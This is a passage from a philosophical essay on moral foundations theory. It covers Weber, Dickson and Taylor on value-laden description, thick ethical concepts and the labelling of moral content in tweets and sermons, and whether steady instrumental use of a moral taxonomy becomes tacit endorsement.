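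For Dickson, judgments of importance have to respect what matters to the people who live with the law. Pojanowski, in *Reevaluating Legal Theory* (2021), recounts Dickson's comparison with an agnostic trying to understand a Catholic mass. The agnostic can see that the Eucharist is central to the mass and that the shuffling of feet is not, without sharing the worshippers' beliefs.

She also has a moral reason for describing law before judging it. People who begin by asking what law is good for may end up venerating it. Weber would probably have agreed. A leading jurist of his day said he would not accept an anarchist as a teacher of law, because anarchists deny that any law is valid. Weber thought an anarchist might make a good legal scholar, since someone who does not share the usual assumptions is well placed to notice problems in them.

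Kyritsis (2018), in *Is Moralized Jurisprudence Redundant?*, accepts Dickson's point that a thing can be important without being good, but asks what it is important with respect to. Serving white wine chilled may be important, yet warm white wine is still wine. The chemical composition of water is important in another way, because nothing with a different composition is water. Dickson wants to identify features that are important in this second way, and showing that importance differs from goodness does not tell her how to identify them. Kyritsis adds that Finnis need not think all evaluation is moral, only that law calls for moral evaluation because people take it to bind them.

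The criticism is a good one, but it is less of a problem for psychologists than for legal philosophers. A psychologist can say that sanctity is important because it helps predict which acts people will condemn and explain why some families quarrel over funerals. Neither reason implies that anyone should care about sanctity. The difficulty arises only if the psychologist says that sanctity is important to morality as such. Dickson would then look to what participants find central, and participants disagree.

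Finnis's method would settle the disagreement by asking which concerns are sound. Loyalty to people who deserve it would be the central case of loyalty, and loyalty to a criminal gang would be peripheral. Whatever its merits in law, this method would make psychology worse, because someone who wants to know why gang members refuse to testify has no reason to treat their loyalty as peripheral.

Indirect evaluation rules out one argument for a long list of moral concerns, namely that people who accept the list will become more tolerant. Dickson rejects such arguments in legal theory. She and others object that they involve wishful thinking, since a belief can have good effects and still be false. The legal philosopher Liam Murphy replies that choosing a view for its effects isn't wishful if there is no fact of the matter. Psychologists could use his reply if Stich is right that morality has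 no boundary to discover, but they should then say that they are choosing their list on moral grounds.

### Taylor's value slope

Finnis argues that people need values in order to describe law. Charles Taylor, in *Neutrality in Political Science*, an essay from the 1960s, argues in the opposite direction, from descriptions to values. Even someone who builds an explanation with no thought for what is good may end up with a reason to prefer some things to others. His argument has six steps:

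1. Isolated findings are neutral. One person may be pleased that French workers tend to vote Communist, and another dismayed.
2. To explain such findings, researchers need a framework, because they can classify political events in endless ways and only some classifications will explain anything.
3. A framework fixes the dimensions along which things can vary and excludes others. An orthodox Marxist, for example, holds that capitalist societies do not really differ in who has power, whichever party governs.
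4. These dimensions bear on human needs, wants and purposes. Needs affect how people act, so nobody can explain political behaviour without some idea of them.
5. If something meets a human need, that is always a reason to call it good, although other considerations may outweigh it.
6. Someone who accepts a framework therefore has reason to judge some positions on its map better than others. Taylor calls this the map's "built-in value slope".

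Taylor defends the fifth step with an example. Suppose someone objects that giving more people medical care would mean too many people dressed in white. Listeners would wonder whether this person was judging the policy bad or just disliked white clothes. They would recognise a judgment if the objection were instead that doctors were plotting to exploit everyone, because that would connect the policy to people's interests. Taylor concludes that "good" and "bad" make sense only in relation to what people need or want.

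Taylor's main example is *Political Man*, a 1959 book by the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset. According to Lipset, conflict between rich and poor never goes away. In some societies the conflict is open and so deep that only a despot can contain it. Others are peaceful because the poor are unorganised and a minority rules in its own interest. In between are democracies, where groups fight for their interests by peaceful rules. If those are the only possibilities, it is hard to prefer anything but democracy. Lipset called the goodness of democracy a premise of his book, but Taylor thinks it follows from the book's account of the possible societies.

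People can resist such a conclusion in two ways. The first is to **override** a valuation, which means accepting it but thinking something else matters more. Harry Lime, the racketeer in the film *The Third Man*, suggests that violent societies produce better art. Someone who prefers violence for this reason can still agree that peace is better in every other respect, so they don't have to change Lipset's map.

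People **undermine** a valuation when they deny that the thing has the property that made it seem good. Suppose peaceful democracies always stagnate and then collapse into chaos. Peace would no longer be available, and the choice would be between controlled violence and something worse. Anyone who believes this has to change their framework. Taylor's central claim is that undermining a valuation always changes the framework, so people who accept the framework can only override the valuation.

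Lipset undermines the rival ideal of Rousseau's followers, who hope for a society in which citizens agree about the common good and do not form factions. If he is right, the harmony they admire does not exist, because a society without open conflict is one in which some people have no voice.

Taylor's second example is harder to dismiss because Harold Lasswell insisted on neutrality, whereas one might object that Lipset was a democrat who let his politics show. In *Power and Society*, Lasswell and Abraham Kaplan said that they were offering no political doctrine and that they used the word "justice" descriptively. They then classified governments as libertarian or authoritarian, as working for everyone or for a restricted class, and as bound by rules or arbitrary. Democracy fell on the attractive side of each distinction. Taylor thinks milder words would not have helped, because the alternatives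 themselves leave so little choice about which to prefer.

He may be too quick here. Taylor notes that Plato defended rule by wise people unconstrained by law, and would never have agreed to call it arbitrary. Lasswell and Kaplan's classification has no obvious place for a ruler who is neither arbitrary nor bound by rules. Some of its bias therefore comes from a missing option, and adding that option would reduce the bias but might not remove it.

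Lasswell also said that a science which helps democracies could just as well help tyrants. Taylor replies that there could also be a medical science of causing disease, but that it would need a special justification, while the science of health does not. Hammersley warns against this kind of comparison, arguing that people largely agree about what counts as health and that social scientists have often assumed a similar agreement about society that does not exist. Even in medicine, people agree less about mental health, and Lasswell's later work drew on psychiatry.

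### Five sensitivities against two

If Taylor is right, the taxonomy of five moral foundations may also favor some moralities over others. It would most likely favor broad ones over narrow ones, and so rank conservatives' five foundations above liberals' two main ones. Haidt and Joseph's comparison with taste encourages this reading. Someone who can taste only sweet and salty food is missing something, so a reader could naturally conclude that a person moved by two concerns sees less than a person moved by five.

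The conclusion depends on the comparison with taste. A psychologist could also list five common phobias, and nobody would think that a person with all five perceives more than a person with two. More sensitivities are better only if they detect something worth detecting, and counting them cannot show that. In a very similar case, Weber allowed that people's emotional responses can become more varied over time, and that a researcher may call this progress if that means only that a mind's scope has increased. But he denied that any empirical science could determine whether it makes people inwardly richer.

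Taylor's argument is stronger when we compare one map of moral concerns with another. Kohlberg's stages place people who appeal to authority below people who appeal to justice, while Haidt and his colleagues do not rank the two. If their map is correct and Kohlberg's is not, people who call conservatives morally immature can no longer cite Kohlberg's stages. In Taylor's terms, this undermines the criticism, and conservatives benefit even though nobody has said that authority deserves respect.

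The choice between Haidt's theory and Kurt Gray's has a similar effect. If Gray is right that people who condemn flag burning perceive a victim, a critic can try to show them that nobody was hurt. If Haidt is right, people may condemn the act without perceiving a victim, and the critic has to argue about whether sacred things deserve respect. Experiments that decided between the theories would therefore affect who has to argue for what. Taylor seems to be right, in this case, that a framework distributes the burden of argument.

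Haidt's explanation does not clearly favor either side. A conservative may welcome its claim that respect for the flag does not rest on a mistake about harm. A liberal may reply that condemning an act that has no victim is just disgust. Both can fully accept the explanation because it does not settle their disagreement. By contrast, almost everyone who accepts Lipset's map will prefer the same part of it.

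### Opinions and needs

Defenders of the list have a reply that was not available to Lipset. He mapped societies by how well they serve people, whereas the moral foundations questionnaire maps people by what they care about. A high score for sanctity shows that someone minds desecration, not that anyone needs protection from it. If so, Taylor's fourth step fails, because the dimensions describe what people think matters rather than what they need.

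Taylor himself allows this reply. He imagines inactive, godless angels with no stake in anything that happens. He says they would have no use for the word "good" except in cultural anthropology, where they would use it as human anthropologists use "mana", a Pacific Islands word for supernatural power, without believing in it. A psychologist who reports sanctity scores can use "sanctity" in the same way.

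Taylor counts wants along with needs, and opinions about sanctity might be counted as wants too. The widow's neighbours in Bhubaneswar want her not to eat fish, and their distress when she does is some reason against it. But her wish to eat fish is also a reason. Counting wants favours giving people what they want, but it doesn't favour having more moral concerns, because a new taboo gives a person another way to be upset.

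The reply works for the questionnaire, but the questionnaire is only part of moral foundations theory. Haidt and his colleagues trace the foundations to problems our ancestors faced, and those problems involved real needs. The theory therefore contains an account of human needs, as Taylor would predict.

It does not follow that people today are better off with all five sensitivities, because a response that once prevented disease may now do little except make people avoid harmless strangers. Weber was suspicious of arguments from adaptation for a related reason. He wrote that, in the biological sense, the few Native Americans who lived around Salt Lake before the Mormons arrived were as well or as poorly adapted as the much larger Mormon settlements that came later. One person may admire what the Mormons built and another may prefer the earlier way of life, and knowing how well each group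 was adapted would not settle their disagreement.

A slope does appear if the purpose of morality is to make cooperation possible, as Haidt's definition suggests. Taylor discusses this type of theory using the work of the political scientist Gabriel Almond, who held that every political system has to perform certain functions, such as passing people's demands on to the government in an orderly way. A system that performs these functions well is to that extent better than one that performs them badly, because people need what they provide.

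If societies need widespread loyalty, deference and reverence to cooperate, a society whose members cared only about suffering and fairness would lack something it needs, and the taxonomy would favour the longer list of concerns. Haidt's definition describes what moral systems do, but it does not establish that they need all five concerns to do it. That is a factual question, and evidence could support either answer.

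People who dislike the conclusion could respond in either of the ways Taylor describes. They could override it by granting that deference holds societies together but insisting that freedom matters more. Or they could undermine it by finding societies that cooperate well with little deference. Defenders of the theory would then, as Taylor says, have to change their account of what deference does for societies.

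Even if the conclusion stood, it would be about societies, not individuals. A town needs dentists, but most of its residents lack nothing by not being dentists. A society might likewise need some people who respect authority and some who question it. The claim that a person with five concerns sees more than a person with two would still need a separate moral argument.

### What Weber, Dickson and Taylor disagree about

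| | What should guide selection | Can a description support a verdict? | What each concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber | What matters to the investigator and the age | Only for someone who already holds a relevant value | Every analysis of culture is one-sided |
| Dickson | What matters to the people who live with the practice | It helps people reach one, but they also need moral argument | No theory of law is value-free |
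| Taylor | What explains how people act, including their needs | Yes, unless something outweighs it | Isolated findings are neutral, and no framework proves a value |

Weber and Dickson disagree about whose sense of importance counts. Weber would let a secular psychologist ignore sanctity if it was irrelevant to her question. Dickson's approach would require her to include it in any account of morality in Bhubaneswar, because people there organise their lives around it. Dickson's approach is better for psychologists who say they are describing a people's morality. It helps less with a list meant for everyone, since a concern that is central in one place may be marginal in another.

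Weber and Taylor disagree about whether facts alone can favour a value. Weber thought that research can show people that a goal is unattainable or what they would have to sacrifice for it, but cannot show them that it is wrong. His example was a syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist, who learns that his actions are useless and even set the workers back. Weber says that if the syndicalist acts to stay true to his convictions rather than to win, these facts prove nothing to him. Taylor could accept the example, because the syndicalist is overriding the objection with another reason to go on.

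Weber and Taylor still disagree about Taylor's fifth step. Weber mentions a Buddhist ethic that rejects all purposeful action as a distraction from salvation, and says nobody can refute it the way one refutes a mistake in arithmetic. Taylor could answer that salvation is a human purpose too, so the Buddhist is disagreeing about what people need. That is plausible, but if salvation counts, almost any ideal will serve some human purpose. The fifth step then excludes very little, and the slope of a map will depend on which purposes a reader recognises.

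Taylor and Dickson disagree much less than they seem to. Dickson says that scholars can choose what to describe without first judging it good or bad. Taylor says that people who accept a description may then have reason to judge some things better than others. Lipset could have studied class conflict only because it explained elections and still ended up with an argument for democracy. Dickson even hopes that good descriptions of law will later help people evaluate it. Similarly, a psychologist could add sanctity to a list only because it predicts how people vote, and a reader who accepted the theory behind the list might then have to give up an old argument against sanctity.

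## Applying moral category names without sharing the values behind them

Researchers who sort texts by moral foundation usually pair each concern with its violation: care with harm, fairness with cheating, loyalty with betrayal, authority with subversion, and purity with degradation. "Purity" can serve as a neutral heading for a set of opinions, but "cheating", "betrayal" and "degradation" are words people use to condemn. Even if a psychologist picked the category of degradation only because it bears on people's values, which Weber called value-relevance, she still has to decide what belongs in it, and it isn't obvious that she can do so without judging what is degrading.

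### Words that describe and condemn

The philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts of this kind thick. A thick concept both describes and evaluates, while a thin one, such as "good" or "wrong", does little except evaluate. Almost any act could be wrong, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out that an act is selfish only if the person gives themselves priority over others in some way.

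The descriptive part of a thick concept is hard to state on its own. *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 3,000 tweets with moral labels, defines cheating as exploitation, dishonesty or manipulation, and degradation as including defilement, obscenity and perceived corruption. Nearly all of these words are thick too, so the definitions explain one condemnation using others. Its definition of betrayal includes abandoning one's group, which is closer to plain description but covers too much. A spy, an emigrant and a woman who leaves her choir have all abandoned a group, but hardly anyone would call the last two traitors.

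### McDowell's outsider

In 1981 John McDowell argued that no amount of care would fix such definitions. His target was non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes and do not state facts. Some non-cognitivists held that a word like "courageous" picks out a kind of behaviour and adds approval of it. McDowell's argument against them runs roughly as follows:

1. If a thick concept consists of a description and a separate evaluation, someone who knew only the description could tell which things fall under the concept, even in new cases.
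2. Nobody can do that without understanding the concept's evaluative point.
3. Therefore, the concept does not come apart in this way.

In a passage quoted in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (Blomberg 2007), McDowell supported the second step by imagining an outsider trying to predict how a close-knit community will use its word for some virtue. He allowed that the outsider could succeed without sharing the community's admiration, but doubted that the outsider could do so "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration".

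So McDowell's argument is a problem for a psychologist who hopes a good enough checklist can replace understanding a moral outlook, but not for one who understands the outlook and rejects it.

Philosophers often explain the outsider's difficulty by saying that evaluative concepts are shapeless, meaning that the things each concept covers share no pattern that could be identified in non-evaluative terms. A blow, a joke and a silence can all be cruel, and it is hard to say what they have in common without relying on an understanding of cruelty. But this may only show that nobody has found the pattern yet, just as water was H2O long before anyone knew it. Shapelessness implies that no such pattern exists, and failed attempts to define evaluative concepts are only modest evidence for that.

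The answer may also differ between categories. Simon Blackburn, a non-cognitivist, grants that "funny" and "gross" are shapeless but thinks that "cruel" and "courageous" are not. The moral foundations seem to differ in a similar way. Bluffing and marking cards both deceive opponents in poker, but only marking cards is cheating, and an outsider could learn why from the rules. Degradation, which is similar to "gross", has no such rules, so a checklist seems most likely to fail there.

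### Hare's reply and Williams's observer

R. M. Hare, who thought that the descriptive and evaluative parts of thick concepts can be separated, answered in 1997 with the example of a hard-bitten person who does not value kindness. This person can recognise the qualities that others call kind. When he meets someone with slightly different qualities, he can predict that people who value kindness will call that person kind too. To do so, Hare wrote, "I do not myself have to esteem the qualities or the person".

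Blomberg thinks that Hare misunderstood McDowell's argument. Hare assumed that "kind" already has a purely descriptive sense to extrapolate from, which McDowell denied. Hare also refuted a claim that McDowell never made, that the outsider has to share the community's values. Both criticisms are fair. Hare's hard-bitten man also gets the new case right because he is confident about what other people will esteem, so he may be relying on the understanding of their attitudes that McDowell says he needs.

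Blomberg still regards the dispute as a stand-off between intuitions, but he puts the burden of proof on Hare because Hare has to show that every thick concept can be separated into descriptive and evaluative parts, while his opponents need only one important exception.

In 1985, Williams described an insightful observer who falls between Hare's hard-bitten man and a member of the community. This observer can come to anticipate how people will use a concept without sharing their values, but has to grasp the concept's evaluative point in imagination. Williams called this the ethnographic stance. In *Ethics, a matter of style?*, an introduction first published in French in 1990, Williams (2021) describes the possibility of this stance as "a basic datum for moral philosophy". Some followers of Wittgenstein held that people learn moral words by joining in a community's practices. Williams thought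 they still had to explain how people can understand another community's moral concepts and yet reject them.

Blomberg complains that it is unclear what it means to grasp a point in imagination, if this is neither accepting the evaluation nor having a description that would serve the same purpose. The complaint is reasonable, but people seem to do this in familiar cases. A crime novelist can work out what a jealous husband would do next by imagining his jealousy. She needs no theory of jealousy, and she isn't jealous once she stops writing. Her example suggests that people have this ability, though it doesn't explain how it works.

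### Speaking for a code

An observer who understands a code can also tell other people what it requires. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called such statements detached. McBride discusses two of Raz's examples in *Detached Statements* (2017). In one, an Orthodox Jew asks a Catholic friend, an expert in Rabbinical law, what he should do. The friend tells him, and both know that this isn't what the friend thinks he really ought to do. In the other, a meat-eater at a dinner party warns a vegetarian friend, "You should not eat this dish." Another vegetarian could say the same sentence to express her own view.

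McBride asks what makes a detached statement true, and rejects the obvious suggestion that it is a conditional, such as "If you intend to follow Orthodox Judaism, you ought to do this." On that reading, anyone who had the intention would really have the obligation, but people can't create obligations just by intending things. If they could, a man who intended to be a serial killer would be obligated to murder people.

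McBride's solution is to apply the "ought" to the whole conditional "if you intend to follow Orthodox Judaism, you act as it requires." A person can comply by doing what Rabbinical law requires or by giving up the intention to follow it. This "ought" requires only consistency, so it does not favour the religion.

Someone who labels texts needs less than this, because she isn't advising anybody. "This preacher regards drunkenness as degrading" is true or false depending on what the preacher thinks. But while the vegetarian in Raz's example knows that his friend eats meat, a stranger who finds the word "degradation" in a column of data may not know whose view it expresses.

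### Is the condemnation part of the meaning?

How much this matters depends on where the praise or condemnation in a thick word comes from. The most widely accepted view is that it is part of the word's meaning. This would explain why it sounds contradictory to say that an act was cruel but in no way bad for being cruel. The view also implies that people who see nothing good in sexual restraint as such should conclude that nobody is chaste, much as people who don't believe in witchcraft conclude that nobody is a witch.

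Väyrynen (2012), in *Thick Concepts*, argues that the evaluation conveyed by a word like "lewd" is usually an implication of using the word, which speakers can set aside in the right circumstances. *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews) describes how such an implication could arise. If only people who disapprove of sexual display call things lewd, and everyone knows this, anyone who uses the word will seem to disapprove.

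Väyrynen's entry on thick concepts in the encyclopedia sets out the evidence. People who object to the word "chaste" avoid saying "Isolde is chaste", "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?" A speaker who uses either of the last two isn't calling Isolde chaste, so they wouldn't be praising her if the praise were simply part of what "chaste" means. Many speakers also find nothing wrong with the sentence "Whether or not Isolde is chaste, she is in no way better for her sexual restraint."

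In *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?*, Kyle (2013) defends the view that a thick term's evaluation is part of its meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replies that saying Isolde isn't chaste suggests that she is unchaste, and asking whether she is chaste suggests that she might be. People who object to the word don't want to suggest either.

Speakers also seem unable to cancel the evaluation outright. "Isolde is chaste, but I'm not saying that's good in any way" sounds wrong to most people, and experiments by Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter in 2021 supported this. Their results count against treating the praise as an ordinary hint, as when someone invited to a party says "I have to work" to hint that they won't come. The results do not refute Väyrynen, who thinks that speakers can set the praise aside, but only in less direct ways.

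Researchers can work with either view. If condemnation is part of the meaning of "desecrate", an atheist who holds nothing sacred will never herself say that anyone has desecrated anything, but she can say that a preacher thinks so. If Väyrynen is right, using the word does not commit her to the preacher's view, but it may still give the impression that she shares it. Stating in the codebook (the instructions for labelling) that the labels report the speaker's view, not the researcher's, would help prevent that impression.

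### An atheist codes sermons

An atheist might have to go through a pile of sermons and mark each one that expresses a concern for purity. She could start with Graham, Haidt and Nosek's word counts from sermons, but the words will not always be enough to identify that concern.

| What the preacher says | What a list of purity words would suggest | What the preacher seems to care about |
|---|---|---|
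| The body is a temple, so do not defile it with drink | Purity | Purity |
| Wash your hands before the church supper, because there is flu about | Purity, if "wash" is on the list | Health |
| Pornography is filthy because of what it does to the women who perform in it | Purity | Care |
| Jesus drove out the money changers because they had made worship a business | Nothing | Purity, and perhaps fairness |

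The last sermon, against trade in a holy place, is the hardest for the atheist to classify. Hare would have her compare it with sermons that believers have already labelled and give it the same label as the most similar ones. But it resembles a sermon against dishonest trading as much as it resembles one against profaning an altar. To know which resemblance matters, she has to see that trade in a holy place can offend believers even when the prices are fair. McDowell and Williams seem to be right that she needs some grasp of what holiness means to a believer.

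Williams is also right that she can understand this and remain an atheist. She imagines the temple as a place set apart, notices how out of place the coins would seem there, and ticks the box. In Raz's terms, her tick is detached, because it records that, from the preacher's point of view, the trade was a desecration.

A coder who shares a preacher's values would not necessarily code the sermons better. A hostile atheist might put every sermon about sex under purity, including one that condemns adultery only as a broken promise. But a devout coder might overlook talk of purity because everyone at her church speaks that way.

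### What annotators agree about

Thousands of real texts have been through a similar process. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) analysed three collections: the 2020 Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which covers seven areas of public debate; a 2022 Reddit corpus from 12 forums; and passages from about 8,000 news documents that Hopp and colleagues used for a moral dictionary in 2021.

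| | Twitter | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 33,686 | 17,885 | 54,867 |
| Annotators | 23, trained | 6, trained | 654, recruited online |
| Annotations | 128,454 | 61,226 | 73,001 |
| Agreement on care | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Agreement on fairness | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Agreement on loyalty | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Agreement on authority | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Agreement on sanctity | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.44 |

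On this measure, 1 means two annotators always give the same yes-or-no answer, and 0 means they agree half the time, so the score of 0.58 for sanctity on Twitter means they agreed about 79% of the time. The news scores are much lower. Training may be the reason, but the texts were different too, and at least two-thirds of the news passages had only one annotation.

Sanctity has the highest score of any category on Reddit, 0.83, but this may mainly reflect how seldom Reddit users bring it up, rather than how easily annotators recognise it. The measure does not account for how rare a category is. If two annotators each marked 5% of comments at random, they would agree on 90.5% of them, nearly always because neither had marked the comment, and would score 0.81.

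Skorski and Landowska provide some evidence for this explanation. They estimate that the average Reddit annotator missed 55% of the comments that expressed sanctity, compared with 42% for care. On Twitter the figures were 59% and 50%.

Nobody had a list of right answers to show what annotators had missed, so the researchers used a statistical model that estimates the likely answers and each annotator's reliability together. It starts from the weak assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong. Suppose one sermon in ten expresses purity. Ann marks 80% of those sermons and 10% of the others, while Ben marks 40% of those sermons and 2% of the others. If both mark a sermon, the probability that it expresses purity is about 95%. If only Ann marks it, the probability is about 35%.

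The model improves on a majority vote by giving more weight to reliable annotators, but it still assumes that each text has one right answer. If a few devout annotators consistently saw purity concerns where a secular majority saw none, the model would probably count the devout annotators' labels as false positives. It could not distinguish false positives from concerns that the majority had missed.

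### Whose values are in the labels?

None of these agreement scores compares annotators who hold different values, so they cannot show whether an annotator's own morality affects the labels. Trager and colleagues recorded their annotators' backgrounds so that other researchers could look for bias. But the English, Italian and Persian tweets had only one annotator per language. Tweets labelled "authority" contain about 15% of the words in the Persian collection and 1% of those in the Italian one. The difference could come from the two cultures, the choice of tweets or the two annotators.

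A better test would ask believers, atheists who know little about religion, and atheists who study it professionally to label the same sermons. If only the less informed atheists labeled them differently from the believers, the problem would be a lack of understanding. If both groups of atheists differed from the believers in the same way, their values would be the more likely cause.

Two annotators labelled the Portuguese tweets in the same collection and agreed closely. On a stricter measure that corrects for chance, they scored above 0.80 for degradation and between 0.61 and 0.80 for purity, cheating and betrayal. However, they reached these scores after discussing their disagreements. Discussing cases is a good way to learn the point of a concept, so their agreement does not show that anyone could apply the labels without learning the point of them.

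The labels also do not always mark disapproval. Among the English examples, the label "harm" applies both to a tweet saying that nobody should suffer for being different and to one telling supporters of gun control to hurt themselves. Used this way, "harm" names a topic, which makes it easier to apply without condemning anything, but readers can infer less from it about what the writer values.

None of these studies included McDowell's outsider. The annotators had all grown up among people who call things disgusting or disloyal, so they could agree on what counts as degradation even if it has no purely descriptive pattern. Their disagreements also prove little, because tweets are short and often ambiguous.

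A word list is closer to the outsider, because applying it requires no grasp of anyone's point of view. As McDowell would expect, word lists detect moral content less precisely than language models trained on labelled examples. Hare could reply that a word list is a poor description and that the trained models use a better one. He could add that the three general-purpose language models Skorski and Landowska tested typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators.

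But those models learned from text full of praise and blame, and they detect a pattern in how people write, whereas McDowell's claim was about the things people judge. Preachers who condemn gambling, tattoos and cremation as defilements may sound alike even if the practices have nothing in common except that preachers condemn them.

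## Whether instrumental use becomes tacit endorsement

The use claim concerns people who apply a list of moral concerns for years, in work that affects others. It does not concern an atheist who spends an afternoon marking sermons for purity and remains an atheist. One example is a mediator who settles quarrels between tenants for a housing association. She keeps the five foundations on a card and asks in turn whether anyone suffered, cheated, turned on their friends, defied the rules or did something disgusting. She has no opinion about moral foundations theory and uses the card only to find out what people are angry about.

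A critic can argue that she will end up endorsing the list anyway:

1. Someone who uses a taxonomy to decide what to look for treats its categories as worth looking for.
2. Someone who does this steadily, in decisions that affect other people, gives those concerns weight.
3. Someone who gives a concern weight without reservation tacitly endorses it.
4. Therefore, instrumental use of a taxonomy inevitably becomes endorsement.

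### What each premise supports

Endorsing a taxonomy can mean accepting that it is accurate, accepting its use of the word "moral", or accepting its concerns as reasons to act. The premises of the argument that instrumental use becomes tacit endorsement do not all support the same kind of endorsement.

Premise 1 supports only a minimal belief about the taxonomy's accuracy. The mediator must think that tenants sometimes quarrel over loyalty, or there would be no point in asking about it. She doesn't have to think that loyalty evolved or that it is separate from authority. Looking for something also doesn't imply respect for it, since customs officers look for heroin without approving of it.

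Premise 2 depends on what "weight" means. A concern has causal weight if it makes a difference to what happens, and normative weight if someone treats it as a reason. Suppose a tenant is disgusted that his neighbour guts fish on the shared landing. He would not have mentioned it, but the card prompts the mediator to ask, and the neighbour agrees to gut fish indoors. The tenant's disgust has had causal weight, but the mediator may still think him squeamish, and may have suggested the arrangement only to keep the peace. So steady use of the card gives disgust causal weight, but premise 3 needs normative weight, because nobody endorses a concern just by letting it affect an outcome.

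Only premise 3 concerns reasons to act, and it applies to people who have no reservations. The argument has no premise that regular users have none, so the conclusion follows only if they always lose their reservations. Whether they do is a psychological question as well as a logical one.

It is also unclear when silence amounts to endorsement. John Locke claimed that anyone who even travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep does not consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard when his only way off is to jump into the sea. A. John Simmons describes a case where silence does count as consent. The chairman of a board announces a new time for a meeting, asks for objections and hears none. The members knew what he was asking, could easily have spoken, and had little to fear from doing so. A mediator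 who picked her own card is like the board members, unless her employer would dismiss her for leaving it blank, in which case she is more like the man on the ship.

### Accepting a theory without believing it

Philosophers of science have a well-developed account of how someone can use a theory without believing it. Bas van Fraassen set it out in *The Scientific Image* (1980), where he called a theory empirically adequate if all its claims about observable things are true. Someone who accepts a theory, in his sense, need only believe that it is empirically adequate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that acceptance also includes a commitment to keep dealing with new phenomena in the theory's terms, and a bet that nobody will have to give the theory up. A physicist can therefore design experiments around electrons, and answer students' questions as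 though electrons existed, while remaining agnostic about whether they do.

Similarly, the mediator can believe that people who agree with the questionnaire's statements about purity will mind fish guts on the landing, without deciding whether they have an evolved sensitivity to purity.

One might suspect that such agnosticism is only lip service. Van Fraassen (2001), in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, answers that disavowing belief in a theory can be meaningless only if avowing it is meaningless too. He adds that a person who realises that one claim could be true without another can believe the first without believing the second. This shows that acceptance without belief is possible, but not that everyone who professes it has achieved it. Van Fraassen himself remarks in a note that people are not very transparent to themselves. The philosopher Paul Teller doubts that there is any difference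 between full-blooded acceptance and full-blooded belief.

Van Fraassen also concedes that nobody can coherently commit to using a theory as a practical guide while believing it is unreliable in practice. Using a list for a purpose therefore implies one small endorsement, that the list works for that purpose. But what van Fraassen calls acceptance is a much larger commitment than the mediator has made. She hasn't assumed that every quarrel will fit her list, and she could stop using it at any time.

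His distinction helps less with reasons to act. Two physicists may behave identically in the laboratory even though only one believes in electrons. But behaviour is a large part of endorsing a reason. If the mediator had treated disgust as a reason in every case for twenty years, it would be hard to believe her if she said she didn't endorse it.

A mediator who considers tenants' disgust at fish guts only to keep the peace differs from someone who endorses that concern in what she would do when respecting it no longer served her purpose. Suppose the building is empty for the summer, so nobody will see or smell the fish. Someone who thinks that disgust at fish guts gives people a reason to act may still see something wrong in gutting fish on the landing. The mediator would have no objection, because no tenants are there to quarrel over it.

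### What goes without saying

Premises 1 to 3 leave out the endorsement of an item as "moral", but people can slip into that endorsement through the way they talk. Stalnaker's *Common Ground* defines presupposing something as taking it for granted, or at least acting as if one does, as background that everyone in the conversation shares. In *What is Presupposition Accommodation?*, von Fintel (2000) describes the common ground as what the participants mutually take for granted and do not regard as open to further discussion. A claim can enter the common ground because someone asserts it and the others accept it.

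The philosopher David Lewis noticed in 1979 that people in a conversation can also come to take a claim for granted without anyone asserting it, which he called accommodation. *Pragmatic Accommodation* (2021) gives the example of a colleague who mentions "my car" at a big European city university where few of the staff own cars. The listeners had not assumed that this colleague owned one, but they understand the remark and carry on as though they had known all along.

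Suppose the housing association prints a form with the question "Which moral concern does this complaint raise?" and five boxes to tick. A mediator who ticks "purity" and files the form has treated disgust at fish guts as a moral concern, though nobody has asserted that it is one. After a few hundred forms, a colleague who disputes this will seem to be reopening a settled matter.

This is still not endorsement, because Stalnaker's definition of presupposition covers people who only act as if they take something for granted. Two atheists can presuppose God's existence while they discuss what God wanted from Abraham. The danger is that someone who was not part of the conversation, such as a housing officer who reads the form next year, may sincerely believe what the mediator only assumed for the sake of the conversation.

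A disclaimer can sometimes prevent use of a taxonomy from becoming tacit endorsement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists cancellability as a basic property of presuppositions, but speakers can't cancel them in every context. "My car didn't break down, because I don't own a car" makes sense, and it removes the assumption that the speaker owns one. "My car broke down, and I don't own a car" contradicts itself. Similarly, a note saying that a complaint may fit none of the five headings works if mediators can leave all the boxes empty. If they can't submit the form without ticking one, that requirement contradicts the note, and they will follow the requirement.

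Even a consistent disclaimer may not change what readers do. *Value Capture* (Nguyen 2024) retells a case from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry about the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by how well they support quality of life. The committee behind the index published the ranking with a long report on how complicated quality of life is, and plainly called the ranking a gross oversimplification. Readers largely ignored the report, and governments became intent on raising their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. The disclaimer shows that the committee never endorsed the ranking as a full account of a good life, but it didn't stop readers from treating it as one.

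### How categories change the people who use them

Using a taxonomy may lead people to endorse it, even if using it does not logically commit them to doing so. Four bodies of work bear on this and support quite different conclusions.

The philosopher Ian Hacking described looping effects, in which people react to the way experts classify them and experts then have to revise the classification. His best-known example is multiple personality. A few sensational cases around 1970 led psychiatrists to look for more. Early patients had two or three personalities, but within about a decade the average was 17, and psychiatrists came to regard large numbers as part of the disorder. Looping is evidence that classifications influence people, mainly those being classified. It can also turn them against the category, as when gay activists fought the classification of homosexuality as a mental disorder,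 which the American Psychiatric Association dropped in 1973. A tenant who hears that he scores high on purity might start to complain in those terms, or he might resent the suggestion that he is a prude, but neither reaction would show what the mediator endorses.

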